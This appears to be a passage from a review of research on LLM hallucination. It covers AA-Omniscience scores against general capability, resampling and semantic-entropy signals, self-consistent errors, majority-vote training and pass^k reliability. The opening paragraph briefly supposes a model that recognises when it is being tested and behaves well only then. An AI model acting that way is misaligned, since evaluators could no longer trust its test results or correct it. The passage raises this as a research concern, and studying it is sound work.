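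A more speculative worry is that pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself. Such a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues answer that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit and might report an intention to deceive. This holds only if the training worked, which would be hardest to confirm in a model that behaves differently when tested.

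Training a model to be consistent could also spoil inconsistency as a warning sign. Suppose a model gives 1887 as the library's opening year in four runs out of ten, 1878 in three and 1890 in three. Its semantic entropy is 1.09, high enough to warn a user. Training that rewards agreement alone could teach it to answer 1887 every time. Its entropy would then fall to zero and, because the correct year is one of the other two, its accuracy on the question would fall from 30% to zero. Also training the model on correct answers would prevent this only where developers have those answers, and the case for self-consistency started from the fact that they are scarce.

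## Does a higher general score mean fewer hallucinations?

Models with higher general scores should give fewer false answers if most of those answers come from missing knowledge. But if most come from guessing, a developer can make a model more capable without making it more likely to say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience on the same models as its Intelligence Index, which offers a way to compare the two explanations.

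### The comparison of November 2025

Jackson and colleagues compared the two scores when they released AA-Omniscience. At the time, the Intelligence Index combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of coding, mathematics and instruction following. None measured hallucination, so the two scores had no built-in link, unlike in later versions of the index.

Two models, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b (at its high reasoning setting), did well on the Intelligence Index but had poor net scores on AA-Omniscience because they hallucinated often. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Jackson and colleagues judged it better suited to factual work than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast, although both are more capable overall. Llama's advantage came from its low hallucination rate, since they place it among the models with less knowledge.

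They conclude that overall intelligence "does not reliably predict" either strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Their evidence is a scatter chart and these examples, without a correlation coefficient, and examples can't rule out a strong correlation. If two scores each followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.7, two models picked at random would still rank in opposite orders on them about a quarter of the time. For the 36 models tested, that would be about 160 of the 630 possible pairs, enough to include some striking exceptions. The examples do support the advice not to pick a model for factual work by its Intelligence Index alone.

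The claim about knowledge is also weaker than the claim about hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) later reported a strong relationship between size and AA-Omniscience accuracy among open-weight models. Larger models also tend to do better on general benchmarks, so AA-Omniscience accuracy probably rises with general capability, even if general capability is a poor predictor of accuracy for some individual models.

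### The leading models a year later

The table shows four leading models on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October and November 2026. The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The error shares, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated using the benchmark's formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share |
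|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the leaderboard, but its hallucination rate is somewhere between 51% and 63%. The published figures are whole numbers, so the rate can't be calculated more precisely. Argon and Carbon (at its medium reasoning setting) share the lowest rate, 4%. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21 correctly and gives wrong answers to about 12 of those, while Argon fails to answer 52 correctly and gives wrong answers to about two of those.

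Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon at its high setting, but also about seven more wrong ones. Carbon therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about three times the credit for a right one. A confidence target of 0.75 sets the penalty at three times the credit.

A model doesn't need to be large or capable to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the next lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must be declining to answer most of the questions it would get wrong.

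### How one model can be both better and worse

The general scores of the leading models rose substantially between late 2025 and late 2026, while the hallucination rates of Anthropic's and Google's models moved in opposite directions. The next table uses AA-Omniscience's original questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
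| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% |

From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by half, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. Fable 5.1 guesses more often when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer about half as often. Whether Anthropic's models hallucinate more or less than they did a year earlier therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

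Artificial Analysis changed its marking between the first row and the next two, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Fable 5's net score rose from 40 in June to about 43 in September, probably because of that change. A three-point shift is too small to explain the whole seven-point fall in the error share.

The general score and the error share can also rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 an Intelligence Index of 66, up from 62 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. It answered 67.2% of all questions correctly, 2.4% partly correctly and 23.8% incorrectly. Fable 5 answered slightly fewer correctly and 22.0% incorrectly. Fable 5.1's extra right answers offset its extra wrong ones, so the net score stayed level.

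*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The article describes the 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible for a model that got 54% right, but the number fits the benchmark's own definition. Argon, a later and more capable Google model, answered slightly fewer questions correctly and far fewer wrongly. It left about 42% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with about 6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The drop in wrong answers seems to come from a change in when the model answers, since it didn't answer more questions correctly.

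Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%, but Astra was 13 points more accurate. Their net scores on AA-Omniscience were almost equal, at 42 and 43, so even a score designed to penalise hallucination didn't separate a model that guesses from one that mostly abstains.

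Argon's hallucination rate also depended on the questions. On version 1.1 it fell from 15% to 4%, while Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that version 1.1 corrected faulty questions. Questions with a wrong answer in the key could account for much of the apparent error of a model that rarely guesses, but they would hardly affect the rate of a model that gives wrong answers to half the questions it doesn't know. Changes in which hard questions remained could have had a similar effect. A low hallucination rate on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

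People who use the newest models often think hallucination is becoming less common. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in what AI can do are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is compatible with a hallucination rate of 57%. A user whose questions are mostly easier than AA-Omniscience's would rarely ask one that Fable 5.2 can't answer, and so would see few invented answers even if the model guessed at most of those. The same user could believe an invented answer about an obscure point of law, because the earlier answers wouldn't have shown how the model behaves when it doesn't know.

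### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models. This makes them a good test of whether that kind of ability reduces false statements. OpenAI's April 2025 system card, a report on how it tested o3 and o4-mini, compared the two models with the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

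| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate as OpenAI defines it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and about twice as many false ones. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. If these rates are shares of all questions, as OpenAI's rates on SimpleQA are, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of the questions and o3 to only 8%. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate would then have risen from 30% to 80%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its smaller size, since smaller models know fewer facts.

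The comparison shows that a developer can improve a model's reasoning and accuracy while making it more willing to guess. Some readers took news of these results to mean that reasoning itself causes hallucination, but the comparison can't show that because o1 is also a reasoning model.

The next generation partly reversed the increase. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that gpt-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search available. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, when the models had no search. Wrong answers fell from 46% of questions to 40%, and accuracy rose from 54% to 55%. When o3 didn't give the correct answer, it always gave a wrong one rather than abstaining, and gpt-5-thinking still did so about 89% of the time.

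Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings is cleaner, because its training stays the same. Moving Fable 5.2 from the high setting to the maximum, which makes it reason for longer, raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, while the error share stayed at 12% or 13%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at the medium setting and 11% at the high one. Carbon may also have answered more questions correctly at the high setting, so that setting could still be the better choice. But extra reasoning didn't make it more cautious, which fits the mixed results Fan and colleagues found for longer reasoning when they tested cited answers.

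### How a correlation can mislead

A correlation coefficient would be better evidence than a handful of examples, but only if it came from enough models. For example, in the July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between R-Judge and MMLU scores fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. In R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of what AI agents did as safe or unsafe.

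The measure was specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judges harmless. Two other measures of the same answers correlated more strongly with MMLU across the 20 models, at 0.76 for F1 (calculated here for the "unsafe" label) and 0.71 for balanced accuracy (which averages performance on safe and unsafe records). A researcher could therefore report that skill at judging safety follows general capability closely or hardly at all, depending on the measure they choose.

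Specificity depends on a model's bias towards one answer as well as its skill. A model that called every record safe would have perfect specificity, just as a model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. In the audit, o3-mini had a specificity of 0.97, while Llama 3.1 8B had 0.04 because it judged nearly every record unsafe. F1 can instead reward a bias towards "unsafe". A model that gave that answer every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Reports of hallucination rates should therefore also include how often each model answers.

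Nine models were also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.85 across nine models, and −0.30 to 0.56 for the correlation of 0.16 across 20. The intervals overlap, so the choice of the first nine models could account for much of the fall. Wang and colleagues similarly found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

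Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. The audit found a correlation of 0.02, but leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to 0.39. The three most accurate entries on AA-Omniscience's leaderboard are an extreme case, because all three are Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings. Counting them as separate models would triple the weight of one set of training decisions.

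A small sample of current scores could easily support either answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model an Intelligence Index of 65, and Carbon and Argon scored 59 and 50 at their high settings. Excluding AA-Omniscience, which makes up 15% of the index, the scores are about 65, 57 and 48. The hallucination rates are 57%, 11% and 4%, so among these three models, the higher-scoring ones hallucinate more. But even if general scores and hallucination rates were unrelated, three models would rank in the same or exactly opposite order on both a third of the time. Comparing only Gemini 3 Pro Preview with Argon would suggest that higher-scoring models hallucinate less.

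Removing AA-Omniscience hardly changes the gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon, because it adds about 10 points to each model's Intelligence Index score. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.2 gains about two points for knowing more and loses about two for guessing more. The index therefore doesn't show the difference in guessing, which matters most to someone worried about hallucination.

### Which measures follow capability

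Accuracy on factual questions seems to follow general capability most closely. It rises with model size among open-weight models, and Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and the Intelligence Index. Argon is one exception. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the index but was five points less accurate on AA-Omniscience, perhaps because much of the index now tests work with tools. Measures that include accuracy, such as the net score, tend to follow capability for that reason alone. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the Brier score with root-mean-square calibration error.

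The error share has fallen in the newest models from both Anthropic and Google, because Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly and Argon abstains more often. Greater capability lowers the error share by leaving fewer questions to guess at, but abstaining less often can raise it again, as happened with o3 and, slightly, with Fable 5.1.

Hallucination rates don't reliably fall as general capability rises. Models with equal general scores can have rates that differ more than threefold, very small models can have low rates, and rates have both risen and fallen between successive models from the same company. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. A year later, Anthropic led on accuracy, and Google had the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models. Such a quick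 change suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train models to handle uncertainty. These results don't rule out a modest correlation across all models.

Artificial Analysis already has most of the data needed to look for a correlation between general scores and hallucination. It had results for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 independent models. Many of the 86 are probably closely related, so the actual chance would be lower. The benchmark is consistent enough for this purpose, since net scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across those models. A useful study would remove AA-Omniscience from the Intelligence Index, keep one reasoning setting per model, and report separate correlations for accuracy, error share and hallucination rate. It would also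 repeat the calculation leaving out one developer's models at a time, and compare pairs of models only on questions that neither answered correctly.

Even that study couldn't show whether capability itself changes how often a model guesses, because developers change their training methods while improving capability. Only a developer could separate the effects of capability and training, by training models of several sizes with an identical method and then retraining a model of one of those sizes with more reward for abstaining. If the hallucination rate stayed flat across the sizes and dropped in the retrained model, waiting for more capable models would not reduce it.

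## Does consistency predict truth?

General benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Agreement among the model's answers might be a better guide. Researchers can measure agreement without an answer key, but they need one to check whether consistent answers are correct more often.

Researchers can test whether consistency predicts truth by comparing answers or by comparing models, and the results can differ. Suppose Models X and Y each answer the same 100 questions several times.

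| | Consistent answers | Of these, right | Inconsistent answers | Of these, right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 54 (60%) | 10 | 2 (20%) | 56% |
| Model Y | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 65% |

For both models, a consistent answer is more likely to be right than an inconsistent one, so consistency helps a user decide which answers to check. But Model X is both more consistent and less accurate than Model Y, so someone who chose between them by consistency would pick the less accurate model.

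### Sorting one model's answers

In early work, *SelfCheckGPT* compared its scores with human judgements of whether each sentence in its GPT-3 passages was accurate, and Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with whether a model's answers were correct. Both measures separated true statements from false ones better than chance, which encouraged other researchers to use agreement as a confidence score.

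Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing C3 on 16 models and six benchmarks with 30 samples per question in each condition. C3 measures how much a model's answers change when a harmless sentence precedes the question. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | C3 | Plain resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
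| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

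These models' self-reported confidence barely predicted whether their answers were correct. Consistency across repeated answers to the same question was a much better predictor. Most of C3's advantage over self-reported confidence comes from this repetition, since the added sentences raised AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than plain resampling on every benchmark, perhaps because some paraphrases change the question's meaning.

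A high AUROC can still leave a user with many wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, where most models do badly, Wu and colleagues also found that 39% of the answers C3 ranked highest were right, averaged over possible cut-offs. C3 put right answers near the top of the list, but there were so few that wrong answers still outnumbered them.

AUROC varies widely across the benchmarks, from 0.917 on arithmetic to 0.597 on statistics. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can be any number, so a model's mistakes rarely match, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. The two benchmarks with the lowest AUROC are both multiple choice. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions on which models kept giving the same wrong answer, perhaps because many models share misconceptions.

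The statistics average also combines two distinct groups of models. Five of the 16 had a C3 AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79, with the largest Llama 3.1 model highest, and the other 11 were below 0.60.

### When high agreement means little

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of plain resampling. It pools 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA, where each has four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

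In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, agreement predicted whether the majority answer was right, but only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was always higher on AIME than on GPQA, as expected if accidental agreement is rarer when there are more possible answers. Ding shuffled the GPQA options and found that part of the apparent confidence depended on the position of the options.

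The next table gives results on GPQA. Its last column covers only the questions on which at least 80% of a model's answers agreed.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer wrong | Majority answer wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 79% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 52% | 48% |

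GPT-4.1 answered more consistently than the smaller models, but its consistency was the weakest predictor of accuracy. Its error rate was 52% overall and 48% on questions where at least 80% of its answers matched. The 80% threshold was not very selective, since 77% of the questions met it.

Because the course had not recorded exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions, using fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (89% compared with 82%), but both models got 48% right.

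On Wu and colleagues' statistics questions, agreement was more informative for larger models, the reverse of the pattern on GPQA. The AUROC of plain resampling was 0.49 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.54 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Validation of agreement in one subject therefore may not hold in another.

### Abstaining when answers disagree

A model can also use resampling to decide when to abstain, as in Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with six small open models. The table shows results without and with the check. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the number of wrong answers prevented for each right answer lost.

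| Model | Right | Wrong | Errors prevented per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% → 74.0% | 22.0% → 11.3% | 3.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5% → 50.0% | 40.8% → 16.4% | 2.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% → 54.9% | 32.2% → 6.9% | 2.07 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5% → 14.8% | 40.5% → 1.7% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% → 32.1% | 21.4% → 1.7% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% → 58.4% | 14.8% → 2.1% | 0.59 |

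The check reduced errors in every model, but the number of correct answers lost per error removed varied sixfold. With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, the check would raise the scores of the first three models and lower those of the other three. It would raise all six scores once the penalty exceeded about 1.7 points, a target of about 63%, so a user who needs to be 75% sure would want the check on any of these models.

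These losses show that disagreement is an imperfect warning sign, since the answer the user would have seen may still be right. Qwen2.5 3B withheld almost three quarters of its right answers because of disagreement.

Altinisik and colleagues propose training a model to generate and answer a related question before it gives its final answer, and to abstain if the reply casts doubt on its first answer. With one version of this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave 75.0% right answers and 10.1% wrong ones. It kept far more right answers than it did with resampling, but also more errors.

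The agreement check also missed many errors. About half of Gemma 2 9B's original errors remained because its samples had agreed on them.

### Errors that come back every time

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) calls such answers "consistent but inaccurate" and points out that researchers seldom test consistency among wrong answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did so in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 extra samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

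Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

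| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, since an error that never varies has zero entropy. Some right answers do vary, and semantic entropy ranks them as less trustworthy than the repeated errors, so its AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other three rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors therefore seem to resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output.

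An error repeats across samples when the model gives it most of the probability. If a model assigns probability p to a wrong answer and draws 15 independent samples, the chance that all 15 give that answer is p¹⁵. This is 86% for p = 0.99, 21% for p = 0.9, and about 1 in 33,000 for p = 0.5. A model that never learned a fact spreads its probability over many answers, while one trained on many web pages that repeat the same false claim can put nearly all of its probability on that claim.

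Measured consistency also depends on the temperature. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first rises to 0.988, and the chance of drawing it 15 times in a row rises from 21% to 83%. Some errors that count as self-consistent in this study would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

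The evidence that some errors are stable is stronger than the evidence about where they come from. Training text is a plausible source because, as OpenAI's researchers note, it inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, and leave both to be tested in future experiments. Ding also points to later training, which can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be true.

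Stable errors also persist when the prompt changes. The students in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested that question. The figure for the smaller models was between 8% and 15%. But on average, only two or three students tested each question.

In medicine, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined a system that collects several candidate answers and works towards a consensus over several rounds. The candidates were unanimous in the first round on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those answers were wrong, or about 8% of all the questions. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A rule that sends a question to a doctor only when the answers differ would have missed all of these errors.

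Majority voting can't correct errors of this kind either, and it can lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among many samples is almost always wrong. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), taking the majority of five answers made no meaningful difference to eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test. The best of them had few errors to correct, since GPT-5 missed only about 12 of 1,037 practice questions.

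A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding information from a second model's internal activity raised the classifier's AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Ding is less optimistic about comparing models because, in a smaller check, some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong GPQA options more often than chance would predict. Both findings can hold because models can share more errors than chance predicts while most of their errors still differ.

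### More consistent models, more clinical mistakes

The studies so far mostly examine which of a model's answers to trust, whereas Mancoridis and Hitzig examine which models to trust. Their tests check whether a model recognises a property that it has just built into its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran the tests on ten models and 491 concepts, then compared the results in medicine with a list of known clinical mistakes.

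The mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). One language model played a patient and another played a doctor. Other models then found the doctor's mistakes and turned each into a short scenario. In one conversation, the doctor proposed an antidepressant such as sertraline to a patient who took ibuprofen. The doctor reported no major drug interactions, but the combination can cause stomach bleeding. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the mistakes and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates.

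Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the confirmed mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they calculated three quantities: Y, the share of the mistakes that the model repeated; A, its accuracy on MedQA questions about the concept; and C, its average consistency on the 12 tests, corrected for chance. They then fitted the equation

expected Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C)).

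The estimate of β₂ was 1.116. A positive value means that more consistent models repeat more mistakes than less consistent ones with the same exam accuracy. A rise in consistency of one standard deviation (0.21 in these data) multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. For example, if a model repeated 60% of the mistakes, the equation would predict 65% for a model one standard deviation more consistent.

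The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from 440 combinations of model and concept. The p-value is below one in a million after allowing for similarities among results for the same concept, but it rises to 0.036 after also allowing for similarities among results from the same model. The larger value is the right one for a claim about models, and it may still be too low because this correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are few groups. Nine models and 49 concepts would give 441 combinations, one more than the number reported. Mancoridis and Hitzig also dropped Gemini 3 Pro Preview from the medical data after its developer withdrew access.

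The result also depends on one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model recognises an incomplete explanation it wrote itself. Without that test, the estimate falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Removing any other single test leaves the estimate between 0.93 and 1.30, although the p-value exceeds 0.05 in three cases.

The tests favour models that tend to say yes, which could explain part of the association. Such a model might also agree with a patient who suggests that their chest tightness is just anxiety, and so repeat the patient's mistake about whether they need urgent care. The data don't show whether this tendency to agree affected the medical answers.

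Differences in general ability are another possible explanation. The equation adjusts for MedQA accuracy, but that averaged 90%, which leaves little room to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Proniakin and colleagues found much larger differences on the mistakes, where GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 15% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 to 53%. GPT-4o also scored near the maximum on several consistency tests. With nine models, one or two such cases can change the estimate substantially.

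Proniakin and colleagues kept a scenario only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, and made some scenarios harder when both models had avoided it. This probably makes those two models look worse than they would on a neutral set.

Many of the mistakes also contain no false statements. One patient's seizures had increased from about once a month to once or twice a week, and the model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The experts judged that the patient needed same-day contact or emergency care. A model can give such unsafe advice without stating anything false, so the study is better evidence about safety than about hallucination.

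### Fitting the two results together

Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether a model repeats more mistakes on the concepts where it is more consistent, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' comparison. They added a separate baseline for each model to the equation to remove overall differences between models, and the estimate fell from 1.116 to 0.147 (p = 0.66). The more consistent models repeated more mistakes overall, but a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict how many mistakes it would repeat there.

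This doesn't contradict the C3 results, because the two studies measure different kinds of consistency and the comparison within models is imprecise. A standard 95% interval around 0.147 runs from about −0.51 to 0.80, so there could be a moderate effect in either direction. Each consistency score for a model and concept is also based on only about a dozen results, most of them a single yes or no. This makes the scores noisy, which tends to push an estimate towards zero even when a real relationship exists.

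Wu and colleagues' AUROC figures support using consistency to rank answers, but not their further conclusion that models are becoming "progressively more credible". They base that conclusion on a plot of average C3 on the statistics questions against release date for 26 models, in which newer models score higher. Newer models may well be more accurate, but a rise in average consistency can't establish that. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA but no more accurate, much like Model X in the example at the start of this section.

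Someone choosing between models should therefore compare their accuracy and error shares on questions with known answers. After that, disagreement among the chosen model's answers can help them decide what to check, if someone has validated the method on that model and on similar questions.

### Training on agreement

Consistency becomes harder to interpret once developers train models for it. In a common method, a model answers a question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

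Training a model on majority votes can make its answers more consistent without making them similarly more accurate. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on AIME problems, once with majority votes as the target and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy did not rise to match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only models already specialised in mathematics improved with majority-vote training. Qwen2.5 3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes similar collapses and some safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes.

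Training on majority votes can nevertheless make a model more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which this training raised a mathematical Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only reinforced each question's most common answer, the majority answers would stay the same, and majority-vote accuracy would not change.

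Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from many problems at once. Each training step adds up the changes from every problem in a batch. Right majority answers tend to produce similar changes because they reward sound reasoning, while wrong ones produce unrelated changes that mostly cancel out. In a batch of 256 problems, equal changes in the same direction add up to 256 times a single change, but equal changes in unrelated directions add up to only about 16 times, the square root of 256.

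The measurements fit this account. Across five models, updates based on majority votes pointed in almost the same direction as updates based on true answers. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the update made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

Wilson and colleagues also reversed up to 30% of the true labels at random, which left the direction of the update intact. Reversing the same share by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right changed the direction. Training on majority votes can therefore work despite many errors if the errors are unrelated, but not if they follow a pattern. Even on mathematics, the model trained on true answers finished with higher majority-vote accuracy.

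Factual questions are a harder case. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, because those errors are shared. Isolated facts raise a different problem. Practising on other questions can improve a model's reasoning but can't teach it the year a particular library opened. On such questions, rewarding agreement would probably just reinforce the answer the model already favoured. Developers who reward consistency, as Pres and colleagues propose, would need factual questions with known answers to find out whether the model had also become more accurate.

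## Does consistency across repeated runs rise with accuracy?

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question can help a user without an answer key decide which answers to check. Evaluators with a key can measure whether the model is right every time, which matters to anyone who relies on it repeatedly. More accurate models fail less often, but their remaining failures could be scattered across many tasks or concentrated on a few.

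### One success in four, or four in four

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that is right 97% of the time almost always succeeds at least once in four attempts, but it succeeds on all four only about 89% of the time. With 16 attempts, the chance that all succeed falls to 61%. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, is more suitable for a refund system because each attempt decides a different customer's request.

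Real failures are often not independent. A model with 97% accuracy can have a pass^4 anywhere from 89% to 97%. It is 89% if the model is equally likely to fail any question, and 97% if it always fails the same ones, like Model A in the earlier town-history example.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to tasks that most people find easy. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58% of the prompts include an image. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts in a family test the same skill with different names, order or layout, so their correct answers can differ.

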